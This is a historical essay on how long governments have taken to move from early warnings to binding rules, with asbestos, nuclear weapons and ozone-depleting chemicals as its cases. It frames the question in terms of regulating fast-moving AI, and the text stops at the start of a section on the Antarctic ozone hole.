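# The historical delay between recognising a danger and binding law or treaty, and what it implies for AI

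## What the delay consists of and how it is measured

Governments often learn of a danger long before they pass a law or sign a treaty about it. The gap can last months or decades. Nuclear weapons, the thinning of the ozone layer, biological weapons and nuclear power all forced governments to decide whether to bind themselves or others, and those decisions took very different lengths of time.

The length of the gap matters most when the technology changes quickly. A rule on asbestos dust that comes ten years late still protects the people who go on working with asbestos, but an equally late rule on artificial intelligence (AI) may cover systems nobody uses any more, or arrive after the harm it was meant to prevent. Some forecasters expect very powerful AI within a few years.

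### Five stages

Any figure for the delay depends on which event starts the clock and which event stops it.

The delay can sensibly be measured from either the early warning or the start of salience. An early warning is the first credible published or official evidence that something is dangerous. A danger is salient when it has the sustained attention of the people able to make binding rules, so an official inquiry that leads to nothing and that everyone then forgets does not count. The two dates may be far apart, because a warning can be in print for years without any minister or legislator reading it.

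The delay can be measured to any of three end points. The first is the signature of a treaty or enactment of a law, which settles the text. The second is entry into force, when the text becomes legally binding on those it covers. A treaty usually enters into force only after enough countries ratify it, and many laws name a later starting date. The third is the start of effective controls, which is the date people most want to know and the hardest to establish. Controls become effective when the rules change what the regulated parties do, through limits, inspections or licences in operation.

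One more event, the opening of formal talks or the introduction of a bill, divides the whole period into five stages:

1. early warning to salience
2. salience to formal talks or a bill
3. talks or bill to an adopted text
4. adopted text to entry into force
5. entry into force to effective controls

Each stage begins where the one before it ends, so the five lengths add up to the total delay from early warning to effective controls. Events do not always happen in this order. Firms sometimes clean up before the law requires it, and the last stage then has a length of zero.

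### Asbestos: one material, several answers

Asbestos is a fibrous, fireproof mineral that manufacturers once put into insulation, cement, brake linings and many other products. Its dust scars the lungs (asbestosis) and causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen.

A widely used start date comes from *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), published by the EU's European Environment Agency. The agency asked specialists on fourteen hazards to date the early warnings, trace what authorities did about them, and describe the costs. The report dates the first "clear and credible" warning about asbestos to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported injuries to asbestos workers' lungs and described the jagged particles that a medical inspector had seen under the microscope.

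*Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the agency's volume, lists what followed. In 1906 a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. British factory officials investigated in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to act. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

The later dates come from the historian Peter Bartrip's *Too little, too late* (1998). In February 1928, Glasgow's medical officer told the factory inspectorate about an asbestos worker in hospital with scarred lungs, and an inquiry began the next month. The two inspectors who carried it out, Merewether and Price (1930), examined 363 workers. About a quarter had asbestosis, as did 66% of those with twenty years or more in the job. Their report went to the Home Secretary on 17 March 1930. The inspectorate met the manufacturers on 8 July,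 the Home Office issued draft rules in September 1931, and the final regulations are dated 31 December 1931.

| Stage | The British dust rules of 1931 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning to salience | 1898 to the inquiry of March 1928 | about 30 years |
| Salience to formal talks | March 1928 to 8 July 1930 | 2 years 4 months |
| Talks to adopted text | 8 July 1930 to 31 December 1931 | just under 18 months |
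| Text to entry into force | 31 December 1931 to 1 March 1932 (some sections 6 or 12 months later) | 2 months |
| Entry into force to effective controls | 1 March 1932 to about 1933, or to 1969 or later | disputed |

So Britain took about 33 years to regulate asbestos dust, or a little under four. Both figures are correct.

Historians disagree about whether the first thirty years count as delay. Bartrip thinks they do not. Asbestos took up fewer than six lines of the chief inspector's 536-page report for 1899, the whole British industry employed 3,762 people in 1921, and a chest specialist complained in 1929 that he could find no mention of asbestos in the standard works on lung disease. Bartrip argues that critics who see negligence are judging the period with hindsight. Two of them, Morris Greenberg and Nick Wikeley, replied that a substantial body of work had pointed to the danger before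 the inquiry began. In *Rejoinder*, Bartrip answered that they had produced hardly any evidence of such work.

Bartrip's figures are good evidence that asbestos was not salient before 1928, but weaker evidence that officials could not have found out about the danger. Deane had described the mortality statistics that would settle the question, though she thought inspectors lacked the time to collect them. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about a patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked his claim. Thomas Legge, a medical inspector of factories for 28 years, wrote in a book published in 1934 that opportunities for prevention had been "badly missed". The argument is partly about whether to measure how long evidence can go unused, which means counting from the warning, or how fast officials work once they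 are trying, which means counting from salience.

The date when controls became effective is no easier to determine. Richard Doll, the epidemiologist whose 1955 study established the lung cancer risk among asbestos workers, treated 1933 as the dividing line between old and new factory conditions. This fits with the deferred sections taking effect around then. Bartrip adds that recorded asbestosis deaths only doubled between 1931 and 1957, while asbestos imports grew about sevenfold. That comparison makes the rules look more effective than they were, because asbestosis develops slowly and many of the deaths in 1957 must have resulted from exposure in years when the industry was far smaller.

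Gee and Greenberg look instead at enforcement, and count two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out the people who installed and used asbestos. The inspectors believed compliance was good, which could explain the low number, but the Parliamentary Ombudsman later severely criticised their enforcement at a Yorkshire factory. The revised rules of 1969 still did not cover users. The charitable reading, which puts the effective date at 1933, therefore holds at best for the factories and not for everyone who breathed the dust.

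If the end point is a ban, the delay after Deane's warning grows to 101 years. The UK's *Asbestos (Prohibitions) (Amendment) Regulations 1999* extended an existing prohibition to white asbestos (chrysotile), the last type still on the market. The minister made them on 24 August 1999, and they took effect on 24 November. Gee and Greenberg give 1998 for the British decision, probably because the Health and Safety Commission published its proposals that year. Exemptions for particular products ran to dates between 2001 and 2005, except the one for vehicle brake linings, which had no end date.

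The EU asbestos ban has a similar spread of dates. The Commission adopted *Commission Directive 1999/77/EC* (1999) on 26 July 1999. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, member states could allow no new uses of white asbestos from 26 August. They had until 1 January 2005 to bring the full ban into national law. The directive was the last in a series of EU restrictions, which covered blue asbestos in 1983, sprayed asbestos and asbestos in toys in 1985, and all types except white in 1991, together with fourteen categories of white asbestos product.

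For some purposes a century is too long a figure, because Deane wrote about damaged lungs in 1898, and much of the case for a ban rested on dangers that nobody had yet described. Researchers in South Africa published the link between asbestos and mesothelioma in 1960, and the finding alarmed people because a few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause. Counted from 1960, the British ban took 39 years. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 victims.

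Cases like asbestos also make governments look slower than they are on average. The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledges that most of its cases are "false negatives", hazards where a warning existed and nobody acted on it. It also examines about 80 claimed false alarms, to fill a gap in the first volume. Anyone who searches backwards from a known disaster will find an early warning, but will miss the equally brief warnings about things that turned out to be harmless. This is a reason to always report the delay from salience alongside the delay from warning.

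### Why some stages are slower than others

Scholars of technology and politics have several explanations for delay, and they disagree about where the time goes.

The pacing problem is the difficulty governments have in keeping up with new technology. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, trace it to several causes: developers know more about their products than regulators do, technology companies can pay far more for talent, and interest groups lobby to keep arrangements that suit them. Officials' ignorance should lengthen the wait for salience, and lobbying should lengthen the two stages between salience and an adopted text. Whether a delay is slow also depends on how fast the technology changes. Eighteen months of talks is quick for a rule on factory ventilation but very slow for a rule on a product that its makers replace twice a year.

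David Collingridge made a related argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology but do not know enough about its harms to avoid them. By the time they do, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming", a line quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), from the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front. The blog treats Collingridge's dilemma as more or less the pacing problem restated, but the two differ on timing. The dilemma implies a long wait for salience, then a second delay in the talks and in the move to effective controls. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes the second delay to groups with an interest in the technology, which have grown up around it by then.

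Asbestos fits the early half of the dilemma well. Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after first exposure, and lung cancer after 20 to 25. By the time evidence about a given level of dust is available, factories have usually become cleaner, and their owners can say that the new conditions are safe. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

The late half fits less neatly. The dust rules of 1931 took under eighteen months from first meeting to final text, with the manufacturers' cooperation. But the committee that worked out the methods aimed at "interfering as little as possible with existing working methods", so the speed was partly due to how little the rules required. When the Commission acted to ban asbestos in 1999, it cited the arrival of substitutes for most remaining uses as a reason. Yet substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, and according to Gee and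 Greenberg asbestos cartels worked to hold them back, so the industry was partly responsible for keeping change costly. In its 2001 volume the European Environment Agency judged that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of information, which would put the blame on the stages after salience.

The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described problems, proposals and politics as three streams that mostly run separately. New law becomes possible when advocates join them during a short opening, which he called a policy window. On this account, the slow stage is between salience and a bill, and its length depends heavily on luck. Once a window opens, legislation can move quickly if someone has a proposal ready.

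In 1979 a British government committee recommended tighter limits on asbestos dust and licences for asbestos removal, but three years later the government had still not put the proposals into effect. In 1982 Yorkshire TV broadcast a two-hour film about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with mesothelioma who had worked at an asbestos plant for a few months. In response, the government carried out the recommendations, and the licensing rules followed in 1984.

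Anthony Downs, writing about environmental policy in 1972, proposed an issue-attention cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm and enthusiasm, realises what a solution would cost, and gradually loses interest. If Downs is right, talks that outlast the public's attention will stall, and enforcement will suffer because it comes after the public has lost interest.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal body. Activity peaked during the period of greatest public concern or just after it, then fell but stayed above its earlier level. In the five comparable policy areas with markedly higher activity afterwards, the level was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before it. New federal bodies are only a rough proxy for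 new laws, and counts by decade cannot show a delay of a few months. Still, the results suggest that governments that act at all tend to do so while people are paying attention.

Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs never made clear whether governments act before or after the public realises the costs. The order determines which stage is slow. If the public realises the costs first, the talks may never produce a text. If the law comes first, the costs become apparent during enforcement, when there is already an agency whose staff and clients have their own reasons to keep it going.

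## Nuclear weapons, from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Political leaders paid attention to the danger of nuclear weapons almost at once, whereas most of the delay over asbestos came before anyone in power was paying attention. A physicist warned two heads of government a year before the first bomb fell, the destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 made the danger obvious overnight, and formal talks opened ten months later. But almost 23 years passed between Hiroshima and the signing of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which limits the number of countries that may have the bomb. Nearly all of that delay came between the opening of talks and an agreed text, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not settle who should give up what, and when.

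### From Bohr's warning to the first talks

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project, the secret American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, and to begin negotiating on international control. In a memorandum for Roosevelt dated July 1944, he predicted an arms race if they did not. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Bohr did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement, or what would happen to existing weapons and raw materials. Neither leader took up Bohr's proposal.

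In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, told the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union took nearly five, testing its first bomb in August 1949.

After Hiroshima, governments moved quickly. The United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission on 15 November 1945, and the Soviet Union agreed to one on 27 December. The General Assembly's first official resolution set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946 (Rydell, *Going for Baruch*).

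### The American and Soviet plans

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American position. Acheson's committee recruited a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, did most of the writing.

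The Acheson-Lilienthal Report came out in March, after about two months' work. It started from the premise that most of the steps needed to fuel a power station are also needed to make a bomb. An inspector visiting a national plant would have to judge whether lawful work had an unlawful purpose, and the consultants did not believe that any inspectorate could provide real security that way. They proposed transferring the dangerous work from individual countries to a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own the uranium and thorium mines, refine the ore and run the plants that produced bomb material. It would also do research on weapons so that its staff could recognise a weapons project. Anyone else running a plant that produced bomb material would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose.

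Countries could still operate power reactors under licence, using "denatured" fuel that the consultants thought nobody could turn into a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the consultants were wrong.

The report did not discuss punishment. If a government seized the Authority's plants on its territory, the consultants expected it to need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, which would give other countries time to go to war with conventional weapons. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world so that no country began with a large lead.

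The consultants at first avoided saying much about how the world would move from an American monopoly to international control. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, says they worried that discussing the transition would imply distrust of other countries and make the plan look American. Acheson's committee made them add a section on it. In the final version, the United States would hand over its bombs in the last stage, and the report did not say when the country would stop making new ones.

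President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. He picked bankers and a mining engineer as his main advisers and changed the plan significantly. His speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but was vaguer about who would own the mines. It also added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto such punishment, and Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic violations. He argued that "the bomb does not wait upon debate" and that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months or less.

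Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, put forward a plan that reversed the order. Governments would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. One committee would then study the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to make sure countries complied.

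### Where the plans could not meet

The hardest problem was whether disarmament or controls should come first. American officials would not give up the bomb before controls were working, partly because the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept a large army. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

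To the Soviets, the order of steps in the American plan looked like a trap. An early step was a survey of the world's uranium, which would reveal Soviet deposits while the Americans went on making bombs. The United States could then abandon the plan, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's own Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint. He said the Soviets had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and Baruch was asking them to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead.

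In 1947 most of the commission wanted countries to "dispose of" their bombs, which meant dismantling them and putting the nuclear fuel to peaceful use. The Soviet delegation proposed "destruction" instead and left out the fuel, which mattered most for safety. The commission could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

The quarrel over the veto was louder but probably less important. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought the veto irrelevant, since the only real answer to a great power that broke the treaty was war, which no Security Council vote could prevent. The United States had itself wanted a veto in the UN Charter, because Congress would never have let other countries order American troops into battle. But Baruch had publicly demanded an end to the veto so often that he had little room to retreat. Soviet officials expected to be outvoted in any body where America's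 allies had a majority, and the veto was their only protection.

The American nuclear monopoly was the underlying cause of both disputes. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have given its air force the locations of Soviet nuclear sites, at a time when several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state.

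At the end of December 1946, after about six months of serious bargaining, the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten members voted in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Security Council could not adopt the report because of the Soviet veto. Baruch resigned. OSTI's *international control*, an official US history, calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947". Delegates kept meeting, according to a historian Wu quotes, "because world opinion would not let them stop". They admitted deadlock in May 1948 and suspended the talks in November 1949, two months after the news of the Soviet test. The General Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952.

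### Whether the talks could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Besides the problems of sequence and inspection, they point to weak support on both sides. Many American officials saw the bomb as a source of diplomatic leverage and as the defence of Western Europe. They also expected to have it to themselves for years, so they saw little reason to concede much for a treaty. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. As late as 1949, a few months before the first Soviet test, a US intelligence report put the most likely date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953, according to an article in Asterisk magazine by Carl Robichaud, who manages grants on nuclear risk.

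Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before the Baruch Plan existed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would probably not have saved the talks. They see a chance of success only if history had been very different, for example if Stalin had died in 1945, the two powers had been roughly equal militarily, or their leaders had been far more worried about an arms race.

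Some critics thought American diplomacy contributed to the failure. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of postwar arms talks whom Wu cites at length, thought the United States may have missed a chance to bargain because Baruch fixated on the veto. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body could take decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases", but nobody pressed the Soviet delegates on which cases they meant. Baruch had already resigned, so his successors were at least as responsible for the missed chance. Summerscales (2026) recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Oppenheimer blamed Soviet non-cooperation first, but also criticised his own government for relying on UN committees instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly.

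Soviet archives give this view a little support. On 9 November 1946 Stalin approved his foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov's proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. This was a real change, since the Soviets had until then seemed to oppose any verification. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes the Soviet cables, treats it as a way to make the Soviet alternative look coherent while the bomb programme continued. It also quotes Gromyko, who was certain forty years later that Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

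A recollection from forty years later is weak evidence, and Zaidi and Dafoe concede that historians know much less about Soviet policy than about American policy. The date of Stalin's programme is better evidence, and it supports their view. The dissenters make a good case that skilled negotiators could have learned more about Soviet terms or kept real talks going for longer, but they offer no evidence that Stalin would have stopped the programme.

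### Smaller aims and new pressures

The next proposals were much more modest. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme that offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted safeguards against its military use. This led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 29 July 1957. The IAEA inspects plants that national governments own and run, an arrangement that Oppenheimer and his colleagues had rejected as unsafe. But their own plan had become impractical, because prospectors had found that uranium was far more plentiful than anyone thought in 1946, so no authority could hope to own all the mines.

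Atoms for Peace helped create the inspectors that a future treaty would need, but it also made the problem harder. It spread reactors and expertise to countries that had neither, and some of them later used what they had learned to build weapons.

Public pressure grew out of nuclear testing. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Fallout reached a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members developed acute radiation sickness, and one died. Lottaz and Iwama, in *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*, trace the protests that followed. A British petition against the hydrogen bomb gathered more than a million signatures, and in 1957 some 225,000 Norwegians signed another after Albert Schweitzer spoke on Radio Oslo against testing. Most people had thought of the bomb as a danger in some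 future war, but it was now injuring people in peacetime. Stopping the tests was also easier to imagine than world control of uranium.

Governments negotiated when it suited them. Britain pressed hard for a test ban, but began negotiating seriously only after it had tested its own hydrogen bombs in 1957 and 1958 and gained access to America's underground test site in Nevada.

On 17 October 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed the first UN resolution on the spread of nuclear weapons. Ireland was neutral and had no nuclear ambitions. A resolution in 1960 asked countries for voluntary restraint until they could reach a permanent agreement. On 4 December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1665, which called for a binding agreement under which nuclear powers would not hand over their weapons and other countries would not make or acquire them.

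An internal account by an Irish diplomat, *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan, 1961), shows how much work the unanimity took. The Irish showed the draft in advance to the American, British, French, Canadian, Japanese, Polish and Soviet governments. To please the Soviet Union, they moved the mention of inspection from the main text to the preamble. They declined to co-sponsor a Swedish resolution that touched on American weapons stationed in allied countries, because NATO members would oppose it. The French said they would have to abstain in a vote, so the Irish arranged for the committee to approve the text without a vote. These steps won both blocs' support for a principle, but left the two most difficult subjects, inspection and NATO's weapons, for later.

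The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, made both governments more willing to reach an agreement. Less than ten months later, and nine years after Castle Bravo, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left underground tests legal, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, so the three governments avoided another argument about letting in inspectors. This fits Kingdon's policy windows well, because the negotiators had been working on a ban since the 1950s and had a proposal ready when their leaders wanted one.

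### The treaty talks of 1965 to 1968

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Robichaud writes that Kennedy's forecast drew on a secret study by the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries likely to acquire them, including Sweden, Japan, India and Germany. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Serious talks on a non-proliferation treaty began in Geneva in 1965, at the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which the two superpowers had agreed in 1961 to create.

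This time Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about sharing them within NATO. The United States had been discussing a Multilateral Force, a fleet with nuclear missiles that several allies would own and crew together. Its supporters hoped that a share in the force would stop West Germany from wanting its own bomb, while Soviet officials saw it as a way of giving West Germany one. In December 1964 the British government proposed a variant, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, which also met disagreement over who would control the firing of the weapons.

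Until the summer of 1965 the United States tried to keep open the possibility that a majority of the members might one day control a joint force. McNamara then offered the allies a say in nuclear planning and more information instead, with no weapons of their own. Lottaz and Iwama describe how this allowed the Americans to reduce their demands. The United States asked only that the treaty permit it to supply allies with missiles and aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons, provided that the weapons themselves stayed under American control. Articles I and II of the NPT are consistent with that position. They forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons, or of control over them, and do not mention American bombs stored in Europe under American guard.

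The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which led the negotiations for the United States, dates the breakthrough to between September 1966 and August 1967. On 24 August 1967 the two superpowers submitted separate but identical drafts, both with the article on inspection left blank. Negotiators spent much of the following months filling it in, because West Germany, Italy and their partners already had their own inspectors through Euratom, the European atomic energy community. The agency also listed nine "problem countries", including India, Israel, Japan and Brazil, whose objections had to be addressed.

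*The NPT at 50* (Kimball, 2018) gives the remaining dates. The General Assembly endorsed the text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 1 July, and the treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970 with 46 parties.

### How long it took

| Starting event | To signature, 1 July 1968 | To entry into force, 5 March 1970 |
|---|---|---|
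| Bohr's memorandum, July 1944 | 24 years | 25 years 8 months |
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 22 years 11 months | 24 years 7 months |
| Baruch's speech, 14 June 1946 | 22 years | 23 years 9 months |
| First Irish proposal, 17 October 1958 | 9 years 8 months | 11 years 5 months |
| Resolution 1665, 4 December 1961 | 6 years 7 months | 8 years 3 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 5 years 8 months | 7 years 4 months |
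| Start of serious talks, 1965 | about 3 years | about 5 years |

The Hiroshima row is the natural choice for measuring how long rival powers take to bind themselves after recognising a danger, but it combines two different treaty efforts. Baruch wanted to abolish national nuclear weapons, while the negotiators of 1968 wanted to stop their spread. The Irish began that second effort in 1958, and it produced a signed text in less than ten years.

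In 1946 each superpower thought that the other's plan would leave it exposed. By the mid-1960s each could destroy the other, each had reasons to fear new nuclear states, and the proposed treaty required neither to give up any warheads. Negotiators then needed about three years to reach agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe list military parity among the conditions that might have made a deal possible in 1946, and the two sides came closer to parity in the 1960s, although the United States still had many more warheads. On this reading, most of the 23 years passed before interests had changed enough for a treaty, and drafting took relatively little time.

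### What happened in the meantime

Nuclear weapons spread and became more powerful during the wait. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, Britain in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964. Robichaud adds Israel, which secretly built one in 1967. In November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, far more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years.

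When Baruch's plan failed, there were very few weapons to dismantle. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Together the two superpowers had more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. By the mid-1960s the American stockpile alone had passed 31,000. Each year of delay made the plan's original aim harder to achieve, because there were more weapons to destroy and more governments had to agree to destroy them.

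The final treaty fell far short of that aim. Baruch's plan would have left every country, including the United States, without nuclear weapons. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits them to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, with no deadline. The Authority would have owned the dangerous plants, whereas the IAEA inspects plants that governments own, and under its basic agreements governments declare what there is to inspect. Enforcement also remained subject to a veto. When the IAEA found North Korea in breach of its obligations in 1993, it referred the case to the Security Council, where any of the five recognised nuclear powers can block a response.

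The date when the NPT's controls became effective is also unclear. France and China stayed out until 1992, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa were among the others that did not join at first. Euratom and the IAEA did not settle their inspection arrangements until 1973. Robichaud likens the early treaty to a white picket fence. Governments strengthened it mostly after shocks. In 1974, the year India exploded a nuclear device, exporting countries drew up a list of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA wrote stricter inspection rules. It adopted them in May 1997, and they apply only in countries that accept them. Effective controls came about 29 years after Hiroshima if dated from the export list, and almost 52 years after if dated from the stricter inspection rules.

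The NPT looks better when judged by its results. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Since 1974, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built their first weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its own. But the treaty is not the only reason. Robichaud also credits American and Soviet protection of their allies, sanctions and the threat of force, and a growing sense that the weapons were not worth having.

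In January 1946, the General Assembly gave its commission the task of abolishing nuclear weapons, which has still not happened after eighty years. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that bans the weapons outright, but none of the nine countries that have them took part.

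## Ozone depletion, from the first warning to the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits the chemicals thinning the ozone layer, was signed about thirteen years after the first warning. The gap between Hiroshima and the NPT was almost ten years longer. Nuclear negotiations began within a year of Hiroshima but then stalled, whereas governments took more than a decade to begin formal talks on the ozone protocol and then finished them in nine and a half months. They signed before anyone had established what was causing the hole over Antarctica, and they started with modest cuts that they could tighten later.

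### The chemistry and the 1974 warning

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, between 10 and 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage crops and cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Chemists created them in the 1920s to replace refrigerants that were flammable or poisonous. By the mid-1970s manufacturers were using them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronic parts.

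CFCs react with almost nothing, which made them safe to have in a kitchen. For the same reason, they survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. A free chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The chlorine monoxide (ClO) then meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own:

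ClO + O → Cl + O₂

After a chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule, it is free to destroy another. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, described this danger in *Nature* in June 1974. They estimated that one chlorine atom could destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's history, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2012).

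The British scientist James Lovelock reported in 1971 that CFCs were building up in the atmosphere. In 1972 DuPont, the largest producer, invited other manufacturers to discuss where the gases went, since the world was releasing nearly a billion pounds of them a year. But nobody yet knew that CFCs could destroy ozone. In June 1974 Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as the danger and explained how they would do the damage, which makes that a much firmer starting date than any available for asbestos.

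### Quick action on spray cans

Molina and Rowland took their findings to the press with help from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. They said that a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States alone, and they called for a boycott and ban of spray cans containing CFCs.

Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) give the fullest account of the response in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. They took part in the later phase-out and are openly hostile to the companies that resisted it. CFC makers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* reportedly suggested that the two chemists were working for the KGB.

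Boycotts and bans began in Oregon and in the cities of Berkeley and Ann Arbor, and the industry split. SC Johnson, which makes household products, began selling sprays without CFCs and advertising against its competitors' products, and Gillette later did the same. The replacements were also cheaper. When three federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, about four years after the warning, almost every American company had already switched.

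In August 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the stratosphere and endanger public health. The agency did not have to wait for proof of damage. The 1978 ban rested on other statutes, so this power went unused at the time, but it became more important later.

Canada, Sweden, Norway and a few other countries also restricted CFC sprays. Most of Western Europe did not, and European manufacturers denied that alternatives existed, even though they were selling CFC-free sprays in the United States.

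### The stall and the Vienna Convention

CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans than in other products. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners said that the alternatives were unsafe or unavailable, and CFC producers found new customers in electronics and aerospace, which used CFC-113 as a solvent. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues) shows emissions growing steadily until 1975, staying level until 1984, then climbing quickly until 1987. Because CFCs last for decades, they kept building up in the air even while emissions were level.

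The science also seemed to become less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984, better measurements of the reactions involved had lowered its estimate to 2–4%. Nobody had yet observed any clear loss of ozone, and the EPA, which had suggested wider limits on CFCs in 1980, dropped the idea.

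International work moved slowly. In 1977 UNEP adopted a World Plan of Action, which mostly called for research. In 1981 it decided to draft a treaty, and talks opened in January 1982. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries eventually argued for a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, which they had already largely given up. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and its factories had plenty of spare capacity. The two sides could not agree on either rule, as each proposed one that would require little change from its own industry.

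On 22 March 1985 the delegates settled for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework convention, which sets aims and procedures and leaves specific limits to later protocols. Its parties promised to cooperate on research, share information and adopt suitable policies. It mentions CFCs only in an annex, in a list of substances that might affect the ozone layer. But the delegates also passed a resolution asking UNEP to reopen talks on a CFC protocol, with the aim of adopting one in 1987.

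### The hole over Antarctica

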